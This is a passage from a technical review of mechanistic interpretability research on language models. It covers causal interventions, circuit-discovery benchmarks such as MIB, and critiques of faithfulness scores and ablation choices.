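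They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the answer month at the last token of the question. Just after layer 18, an eight-dimensional subspace reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 100%. With 12 possible months, this test is much harder to pass by luck than a yes-or-no test.

Yet "answer month" was a poor description of what the subspace held. When Feucht and colleagues copied its contents from "six months after August" into ordinary addition prompts, the model output 14 (6 + 8), not 2. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where its output was exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the subspace's contents often made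 it output the correct sum, in this case 30.

Swapping the subspace's contents between two questions about months can't show whether it holds the sum or the answer month. If it holds a sum of 15, later layers turn that into March, so both explanations always predict the same output. Their predictions differ only in a task where the model outputs the sum itself.

The model represents the sum as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so an intervention that changes the sum has to specify several positions at once. There is no single direction for "a smaller number". On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ lies at the angle $360° \times n/T$. Changing 7 to 6 therefore means moving from 180° to 0° on the circle with period 2, from 144° to 72° on the circle with period 5, and from 252° to 216° on the circle with period 10.

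Feucht and colleagues found these circles in addition prompts and then successfully used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. But they had to place the activations at ten times their usual distance from the centre of each circle, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

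They also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. A test for only "odd or even" would have found a real variable, but only a small part of the one the model uses. The study covers a single model and doesn't explain how later layers turn a sum of 14 into "February".

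### Paths between values

In later layers, the answer itself does lie on a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied layer 28 of the same model, where they also found open curves for letters and people's ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

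A straight line between two points on a circle passes through its inside. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Thursday and Sunday is only 0.22 from the centre, the point equally far from every day. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but on straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes moved to unrelated words. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without intervention. On average, this distance was 2.8 times as large for the straight paths as for the curve.

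Part of this result follows from the design, because the curve passes through the average activations for the days in between, and those should produce ordinary answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The path they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line does. For weekdays, its $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

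*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution that a language model infers. The standard deviation is 100, and the aim is to move the mean from 300 to 500. If we move the activations in a straight line from their average for a mean of 300 towards their average for 700, the distribution is too wide by the time its mean reaches 500. Moving them along the curve through the averages for intermediate means preserves the distribution's shape. A test that compared only the means would not detect this difference. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224.

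Researchers can avoid these difficulties by dividing a quantity into "high" and "low", as Wu, Geiger and colleagues did with prices in their 2023 study of the language model Alpaca. But this discards information. If ages of 50 and over count as high, the explanation predicts the same result whether we replace 30 with 51 or with 99, and no change if we replace 51 with 99. A network that stores the exact age and one that stores only "high" or "low" can both pass every such test.

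To test whether a model represents a variable's exact value or only which side of a cutoff it falls on, researchers can swap two values on the same side in a task whose output depends on the exact value. Feucht and colleagues did essentially this, using addition prompts to distinguish 3 from 15.

### Different explanations for different inputs

An average score can also hide differences in how a network handles different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. In the first four layers, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In the layers between, every explanation with a partial sum, such as "the network has added the first two numbers", was right for some swaps and wrong for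 others.

They therefore combined several high-level models into one that uses a different model for each group of inputs. To form the groups, they proceed as follows:

1. For each candidate explanation, they swap its variable between every pair of inputs, in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps agree with the explanation, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. They start with the inputs that do best overall and add more for as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold.
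3. They assign the largest group found in this way to its explanation, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. They leave any remaining inputs to a *trivial* explanation, which includes only the final answer and no intermediate steps.

The *strength* of the combined model is the share of inputs with a nontrivial explanation. A lower threshold lets an explanation cover more inputs but makes it less accurate on them. In the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% and above, but there was no difference at 80%.

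The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, no single explanation covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of explanations covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

As with the carry, we need to compare these numbers with a baseline, because a patch that does nothing passes whenever the explanation predicts no change. If we keep only the inputs for which a yes-or-no variable is "yes", the explanation predicts no change for any swap between them, so a patch that does nothing covers half of the inputs. A second, unrelated variable can cover half of the rest in the same way, for a total of 75%. The combination that covered 75% therefore only matched this baseline, while the one that covered 88% beat it.

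This problem is much smaller when a variable has more values. In the addition task, the most common sum of the first two numbers is 11, which occurs on only 10% of inputs, so a patch that did nothing could cover only about a tenth of the inputs this way.

Pîslar and colleagues tested every possible input, so no new inputs remain for checking the groups. But their procedure only lists inputs and doesn't give a rule for when the network uses each method.

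### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for a rule that predicts which inputs an explanation holds on. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and find a candidate alignment map. Then they connect two inputs if swaps in both directions agree with the explanation, and search for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket from either a description of the input or the model's own features.

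They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". They deliberately started with a poor explanation, that a certain place in the network holds the final answer. This explanation had an IIA of 78%. They could see why from the buckets, because "A and B" was always false in one and always true in the other. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so this place probably held only C.

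A short calculation supports this. If the place held only C, a swap would fail when C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. With A, B and C each true half the time, this happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{3}{16}$, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the one Li and colleagues measured. They then added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula.

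In the second experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position, a variable with ten values. Overall, only 24% of pairs were connected. The explanation worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one. The IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used this rule, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

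The third experiment used RAVEL, a benchmark of many-valued facts about things such as cities. A subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to hold a city's language had an IIA of 14.3%. Sorting produced buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

The 98% for Gemma is better evidence than the 98% for Llama. Gemma's bucket contains several positions, so many of the swaps should change the answer. But Llama's swaps between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so a patch that did nothing would pass. It would also pass in the logic task's second bucket, where the answer is always "true". Li and colleagues conclude that Llama's subspace does not represent language in general.

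### When a narrower claim is honest

An explanation that holds only under certain conditions is acceptable if researchers can check those conditions before testing it. For example, the ideal gas law fails at high density, but physicists can measure a gas's density before they check whether the law holds. Similarly, researchers can tell whether a question is about one of the first three statements or the last before they try any swaps. If they instead define the condition as the inputs on which the swaps succeeded, a wrong explanation can pass, because a search through enough inputs will find some group on which it does.

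An explanation can be wrong even if it holds on new inputs that meet a clear condition. For example, someone might claim that a model adds each column of digits separately and never carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 55 sum to 9 or less. If we restrict the claim to these pairs, it predicts every answer correctly, even after swaps that change the answer, and a classifier could easily learn the condition. But a model that always computes a carry would pass the same tests, because the carry is 0 on all of these inputs.

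We can test an explanation that covers only sums without a carry by swapping in a carry from a sum that has one. For example, we could take the model's representation of the carry in 27 + 64 and put it into the model's computation of 18 + 11. If the answer rises from 29 to 39, the model uses a carry even on sums that don't need one, and the explanation leaves out part of the mechanism.

Researchers can also make the score within a group more informative by counting only the swaps that should change the answer, so that a patch with no effect scores zero. They can report what share of inputs the group covers. They can also apply the same sorting to explanations they know to be false and check how large a group results, just as Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to false versions of the carry.

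## Benchmarks on pretrained language models

Each of the studies so far used its own tasks, models and pairs of inputs, so their scores are hard to compare. If one method reaches an IIA of 90% on weekdays and another reaches 60% on sums, the first method may be better, or it may have had an easier task. A *benchmark* fixes the tasks, models, inputs and scoring, so only the method varies.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a pretrained language model's behaviour, so benchmarks score methods by intervening on the model. They measure how closely the components a method selects reproduce the model's behaviour, or how reliably the directions it finds change that behaviour as predicted. The methods that score best may not be the ones that most often find the correct explanation.

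### CausalGym and RAVEL

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing a direction that carries a grammatical feature, one of which was to pick it at random. They used 29 tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They swapped the activations along a single direction from one sentence into the other and measured the effect as

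$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

where $y_b$ is the right word for the base, $y_s$ is the right word for the source, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities on the base before and after the swap. If "is" falls from 90% to 10% and "are" rises from 10% to 90%, the effect is $\ln(9 \times 9) \approx 4.4$. A swap that does nothing scores 0.

In the largest model, distributed alignment search (DAS) had an average effect of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe. But DAS was the only method that learned from the model's outputs, so it might have created some of the effect. To measure this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words in each task with "dog" and "give". Whether the subject is singular or plural should not affect which of these words the model predicts, so a large effect here shows that a method can produce one even when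 there is no mechanism to find.

With this control effect subtracted, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. The probe's score rose because its swaps sometimes moved "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. The correction somewhat favours the probe, because a probe depends only on which sentences belong to which class. Its direction was therefore the same in both tasks, whereas DAS could learn a new direction for the arbitrary words. Still, the control shows that a large effect from DAS is weak evidence of a mechanism.

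*RAVEL* (2024) added the requirement that an intervention on one attribute not change the others. If we replace Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. A patch that copies everything about Tokyo would fail. The benchmark covers five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS with a multi-task objective performed best.

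### The design of MIB

MIB, the benchmark that proposed the carry as a variable, has two tracks. In the *circuit track*, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance for a task. In the *variable track*, it looks for the part of an activation vector that holds a given variable. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that they had not:

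- completing sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the drink
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about colours, where the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?")
- answering multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, from an easy set and a hard set called ARC

The variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

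The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track adds a small InterpBench network, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, and all methods take their replacement activations from these. Fixing them matters because pairing an input with different counterfactuals could reveal different components and change the ranking.

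Participants never see the private test sets. They upload their circuits, or their maps from activations to features, and the organisers run them. The private sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which guards against maps that memorise names. Some test sets are small. The private colour set has only 50 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

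Mueller and colleagues also concentrated on model-task combinations in which the model already has at least 75% accuracy, which is sensible because a model that mostly guesses may have no mechanism for the task. The circuit track uses 12 of the 24 possible combinations, counting addition, subtraction and the two sets of science questions separately. Llama is tested on every task and GPT-2 only on sentence completion. The larger models are therefore also tested on the harder tasks, and only sentence completion allows a comparison across all four models.

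### Two scores for circuits

The organisers score each circuit by its faithfulness $f$, with replacement activations from the counterfactual input. One value of $f$ describes one circuit, but a method that ranks connections produces a circuit of every size. MIB therefore has two scores that cover the whole range, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk$$

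where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose that two methods produce circuits with the following faithfulness:

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
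|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, each stretch adds its width times its average height. For method A,

$$\text{CPR} = 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.07$$

$$\text{CMD} = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$$

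Method B has a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.09, so A has the better CPR and B has the better CMD. At 50%, A's circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because it leaves out components that reduce support for that answer. A is therefore useful for finding the parts that make the model good at the task, while B is better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

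Circuits with less than 1% of the connections are the ones a person could hope to read, but they hardly affect either score. As long as $f$ stays between 0 and 2, together they can change CMD by at most 0.01.

### Rankings on a known circuit and on natural models

Most of the baselines are versions of *edge attribution patching*, or EAP. Instead of patching every connection in a separate run, EAP estimates the effect of a patch as the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output would respond to a small change:

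$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all connections. The estimate is good only if the output responds linearly. A refinement called *integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, or between the two sets of activations.

Versions of EAP also differ in the replacement value, which can come from the counterfactual input, be an average, or be a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible ("optimal ablation"). Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients outperform plain EAP, circuits made of connections outperform circuits made of whole components, and counterfactual values work best.

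The table gives Arad and colleagues' scores for five versions on the network with a known circuit and on natural models. For the known circuit, the score is the AUROC, the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. A higher AUROC is better, as is a lower CMD.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, sentences (CMD) | Qwen 2.5, sentences (CMD) | Qwen 2.5, colours (CMD) | Llama 3.1, hard science (CMD) |
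|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations, counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | not run |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

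EAP with averages scores higher than the counterfactual version on the known circuit (0.78 to 0.73) but does far worse on GPT-2, where its CMD is 0.29 and the counterfactual version's is 0.03. The counterfactual version has the lower CMD in all 11 columns for natural models, though the gap is only 0.02 on hard science questions.

Chance could explain the result on the known circuit. A random order should have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the one in the table scored 0.44. That deviation of 0.06 is larger than the gap between the two versions of EAP, and the benchmark has only one network with a known circuit.

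Unlike CMD, AUROC also gives every connection in the circuit equal weight. If the circuit has 20 connections and a method ranks 19 of them at the top and one at the bottom, its AUROC is still 0.95. But if the model can't do the task without that last connection, the method's circuits will perform badly at almost every size, and its CMD will be poor.

On natural models, the counterfactual version has an advantage because the organisers use counterfactual values for every evaluation. It estimates the effect of the same replacement used in the evaluation, while the version that uses averages estimates the effect of a different one. This is probably the main reason for the large gap on GPT-2. Scoring both versions again with mean ablation would show how much of the gap remains.

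Both versions of EAP use the same gradients, so the very small gradients that strict training left in InterpBench networks may not explain this result. Gupta and colleagues also trained these networks on swaps between inputs, which should help the counterfactual version if it helps either. Computing CMD on the artificial network too would separate the effect of the network from the effect of the score.

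Until someone does this, we can't use the known circuit to determine whether a low CMD on GPT-2 means that a method found the right connections. The rankings on natural models also differ from one another. Integrated gradients over activations ranks first or ties for first on GPT-2 and Qwen, but ranks last among the methods tested on Llama with hard science questions.

### What the competition added

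Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, and their best version averages the scores of four. On GPT-2, it raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Its CMD was 0.03, no better than that of either exact patching or integrated gradients.

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that the estimated effect of a connection can be positive on one sample of the data and negative on another. They re-estimated the effects on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose sign kept changing. On sentence completion, their circuits had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 in all four models. But on the colour questions in Llama, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP with counterfactual values.

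Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On sentence completion, their CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen, so a result on one small model was a poor predictor even for another small model doing the same task.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one depends on the score. Many cells in their results are empty, especially for the larger models. No team has a score for science questions in Llama, and the methods that Mondorf and colleagues entered have scores only for GPT-2 and Qwen, so the competition doesn't show whether averaging several methods still helps in larger models. The organisers didn't measure running time, so they couldn't say whether the methods needed too much computation to run on 8 billion parameters. A team may instead have lacked access to processors before the deadline.

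### Locating the carry and other variables

In the variable track, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table gives the average over layers and sets of counterfactual inputs as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Carry, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | City's country, Llama 3.1 | Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) |
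| Swap selected sparse autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) |
| Swap selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) |
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | not run | 53 (65) | 70 (79) | not run |
| DAS with a small neural network | not run | not run | 70 (78) | 81 (94) |

DAS is usually the best baseline, as it was in CausalGym before the correction. Features from sparse autoencoders never had a higher average than single neurons. In the best layer, they led on three variables in Gemma (the carry, a city's continent, and a city's language), by one point each.

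For the carry, DAS scored 54% on average and 65% in the best layer of Llama. In Gemma it scored only 31% and 35%, and in the best layer it did no better than swapping the whole vector. A patch with no effect would score 50% on random sums, but these figures average over several sets of pairs, so 50% is not the right baseline. Arad and colleagues list no score for such a patch, which would make the low numbers easier to interpret.

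A low score can mean that DAS failed to find the carry or that the model doesn't compute one. The benchmark can't distinguish between the two, because Mueller and colleagues chose the variable based on how people add. Averaging over layers also makes the scores harder to interpret. If a model computes the carry in its middle layers, a good method should fail in the earlier ones, which lowers its average.

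A high score is also ambiguous. The slightly more flexible map that Sutter and colleagues fitted to Llama produced the effect of a carry and would count as progress on a leaderboard, but they then showed that it was probably a parasite feature.

Hirlimann and colleagues entered two methods in the competition, both of which add non-linear steps to DAS. In Llama, the methods raised the average on RAVEL by 8 to 12 points, depending on the attribute. The gain was 1 to 4 points on the colour questions, which is small for a test set of 50, and zero on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps can find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls to rule this out.

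The warning may apply less to the version with a small neural network, because Arad and colleagues say it uses that network only during training. If so, the final map can't store answers in the network. But the map could still join two unrelated directions. The benchmark could check for this by also requiring each method to run on a false variable, such as a carry that changes the answer by 7, or on arbitrary words, as in CausalGym. A gain on RAVEL would be more convincing if the score on the false variable didn't rise too.

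### The 2026 leaderboard

The circuit track's leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, report first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a single ranking of components that should work at every circuit size. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
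2. Turn the current importance scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model on the base input. Replace each component's activation with a mixture, $\alpha$ times its own value plus $(1 - \alpha)$ times its value on the source input, where $\alpha$ is its weight.
4. Adjust the importance scores by gradient descent so that the model prefers the right answer more strongly.

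A larger budget never lowers any weight, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Earlier methods that learn such weights had to train separately for each circuit size, which took about 50 times as much compute in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

A CPR of 5.6 is far above the 1.0 of a circuit that behaves exactly like the model. On average over sizes, these circuits prefer the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. This also puts a limit on their CMD, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1:

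$$\text{CMD} \geq \lvert 1 - \text{CPR} \rvert = 4.6$$

A random order has a CMD of about 0.75, so the circuits that came first on the leaderboard match the model's behaviour much worse than random ones do. This is not a flaw in the method, because Arora and colleagues trained it to strengthen the right answer, but first place doesn't mean that it gives the best explanation of the model.

The same inequality shows that the two competition scores listed for a method don't always describe the same circuits. For sentence completion in Gemma, integrated gradients over inputs have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, but circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.2.

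Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for low values at others. Second, CPR gives half its weight to circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, so large circuits dominate the score. A random ordering of the components scores about 0.25 just because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that range.

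They propose a score called *compactness*. It takes the share of inputs on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 10% to 100%. This fixes both problems, but compactness still measures how well a circuit does the task, so a circuit that corrected the model's mistakes would score higher than one that reproduced them.

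On an extended set of tasks, which includes single neurons and sparse autoencoder features as components, their method had the highest CPR for every kind of component. On compactness, it was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. Weak gradient methods ranked the attention heads similarly to their method, but ranked the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) differently. Exact patching of one component at a time agreed with their method on both, which suggests that the weak methods' MLP rankings are inaccurate.

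Two other papers from 2026 report CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests RelP, which changes how gradients pass through parts of the network. In Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to those of EAP and integrated gradients on three tasks.

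### Tasks, models and explanations outside the benchmark

All of MIB's tasks have short answers, and its circuit scores are based on the model's preference between two possible next tokens. These scores don't apply directly to a paragraph of reasoning, where a model can express the same answer in many ways. The 75% rule also excludes tasks that a model often gets wrong, although those errors may be what a researcher most wants to explain.

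The choice of tasks is narrow partly because patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in the right respect and match in everything else. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the difficulty of building such pairs from ordinary datasets has kept researchers mostly on the same standard tasks. *CircuitKIT* offers templates that turn a table of questions and answers into pairs, and it runs on models with several billion parameters.

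The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, and the evidence is already limited at that size. The competition's results include scores for exact patching of connections only for GPT-2 and Qwen, so there is no exact ranking to compare the approximations with for Gemma and Llama. A larger model would require more compute and might also rely more on backup components, which can be missed when the effect of each connection is estimated separately.

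The circuit track also doesn't test what the parts of a circuit do. Two researchers could submit the same circuit with opposite accounts of how it works and get the same score. Khan and colleagues note that MIB and similar benchmarks score only where a circuit is, so they built a benchmark for explanations of its components.

The variable track tests an account of the mechanism, but only one that the designers wrote in advance. For addition problems, the variable is the carry. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents sums as positions on several circles, and a method that found those circles but no carry would score low.

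## Experiments that test the evaluation scores themselves

A benchmark applies the same test to different methods. Researchers can also keep one circuit and change only the test, so any change in the score comes from the test.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried this on the circuit that an earlier team had traced by hand in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. Anyone who ablates a circuit has to make six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace their activations with, at which tokens to do so, whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

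The earlier team reported a score of 87%, the share of the model's preference for the right name that remained after they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. Miller and colleagues then varied the replacement method. The score rose when they replaced single connections instead of whole components, and the median was well over 100% when they used the exact connections and token positions of the original hypothesis. For whole components, the score fell when they used activations from other inputs instead of averages, and also when they intervened at every token.

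The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 4.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 3.25/5 = 65% of the preference. If we compute the percentages first, we get 200% and 50%, which average 125%. On the real prompts, computing the percentages first also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

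Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues studied the compiled Tracr network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation deletes it and the network fails. An earlier study had tested three discovery methods that resample against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. When tested against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

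So two ablations can test two different claims, and a researcher should say which claim they are testing. But differences between claims don't explain all of the variation in scores. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and that number isn't part of any hypothesis about GPT-2.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Unstable scores would do less harm if they always put circuits in the same order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the order. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, using two measures:

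- Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts. Higher is better.
- Their measure of behaviour $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit and the full model agree, including the model's mistakes. For one task, which asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, $Q$ is instead the share of valid answers.

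Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The score *misranks* the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They always measured $Q$ with resampled activations outside the circuit, while they measured $F$ with resampled, average or zero activations.

To keep discovery methods out of the first experiment, Geng and colleagues started from known circuits and replaced between one part and 75% of the parts with parts from outside the circuit. They used four tasks with published circuits (three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model) and ten InterpBench networks. When $F$ also used resampling, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the edited pairs on the four published tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. When $F$ used zeros instead, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs on the task about years, which is about the error rate of random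 guessing.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four published tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the worse circuit.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
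| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses are smaller than the percentages in the first column, 13.2% to 24.4%, might suggest. A loss of one or two points means one or two prompts out of 100, so some of these pairs would probably come out the other way round on another 100 prompts. Large losses were rare under resampling. Among about 50,500 edited pairs on the published tasks, choosing by the score gave a circuit at least 5 points worse in 333 cases (0.7%), compared with 10,607 cases (21%) under zero ablation. The evidence against zero ablation is therefore much stronger than the evidence against resampling.

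### What counts as the better circuit

The use of $Q$ as the standard is also open to question. $Q$ depends on resampling, so when $F$ uses zeros and the two scores disagree, the experiment shows only that the two ablation methods give different results. Trusting resampling over zeros requires a further argument. The scores also measure different things, because $F$ compares all the probabilities and $Q$ compares only the final answers. If a circuit changes the final answer by lowering its probability from 51% to 49%, that case counts as a disagreement in $Q$, even though the distribution hardly changes.

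Geng and colleagues defend $Q$ by noting that the known InterpBench circuits score 97% to 100%, and that $Q$ generally falls as they replace more of a known circuit. But their results also include evidence against it. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found with integrated gradients had a higher average $Q$ than the known circuit of the same size, so someone choosing circuits by $Q$ would usually reject the one the network's designers had specified. On one of the published tasks, completing Python documentation, even the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers, so $Q$ is comparing circuits that mostly fail to reproduce the model's answers.

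Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being its mechanism. They show that a common score often disagrees with another reasonable score, sometimes by a lot, so a ranking based on one score is unsafe. Changing the formula alone does not fix this. Across the three ablations, three different scores all favoured the worse of two discovered circuits in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the published tasks.

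### Context distortion

When a researcher replaces the activations outside a circuit, the components inside it still compute, but some of their inputs have changed. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*. A circuit that matches the model less well than another may still get a better score because it tolerates the changed inputs better.

They tested this idea on 100 misranked pairs, chosen so that the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one of the two was the task's known circuit. For each pair, they did the following:

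1. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. They picked some of these groups at random and gave their connections the activations from the unmodified model.
3. They left the circuits and all other replacements as they were, and checked whether the score now favoured the better circuit.
4. They tried ten random choices at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%.

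In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. These include 49 of the 50 cases that involved resampling, so activations from real inputs can also distort the context. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs of a single component, was enough.

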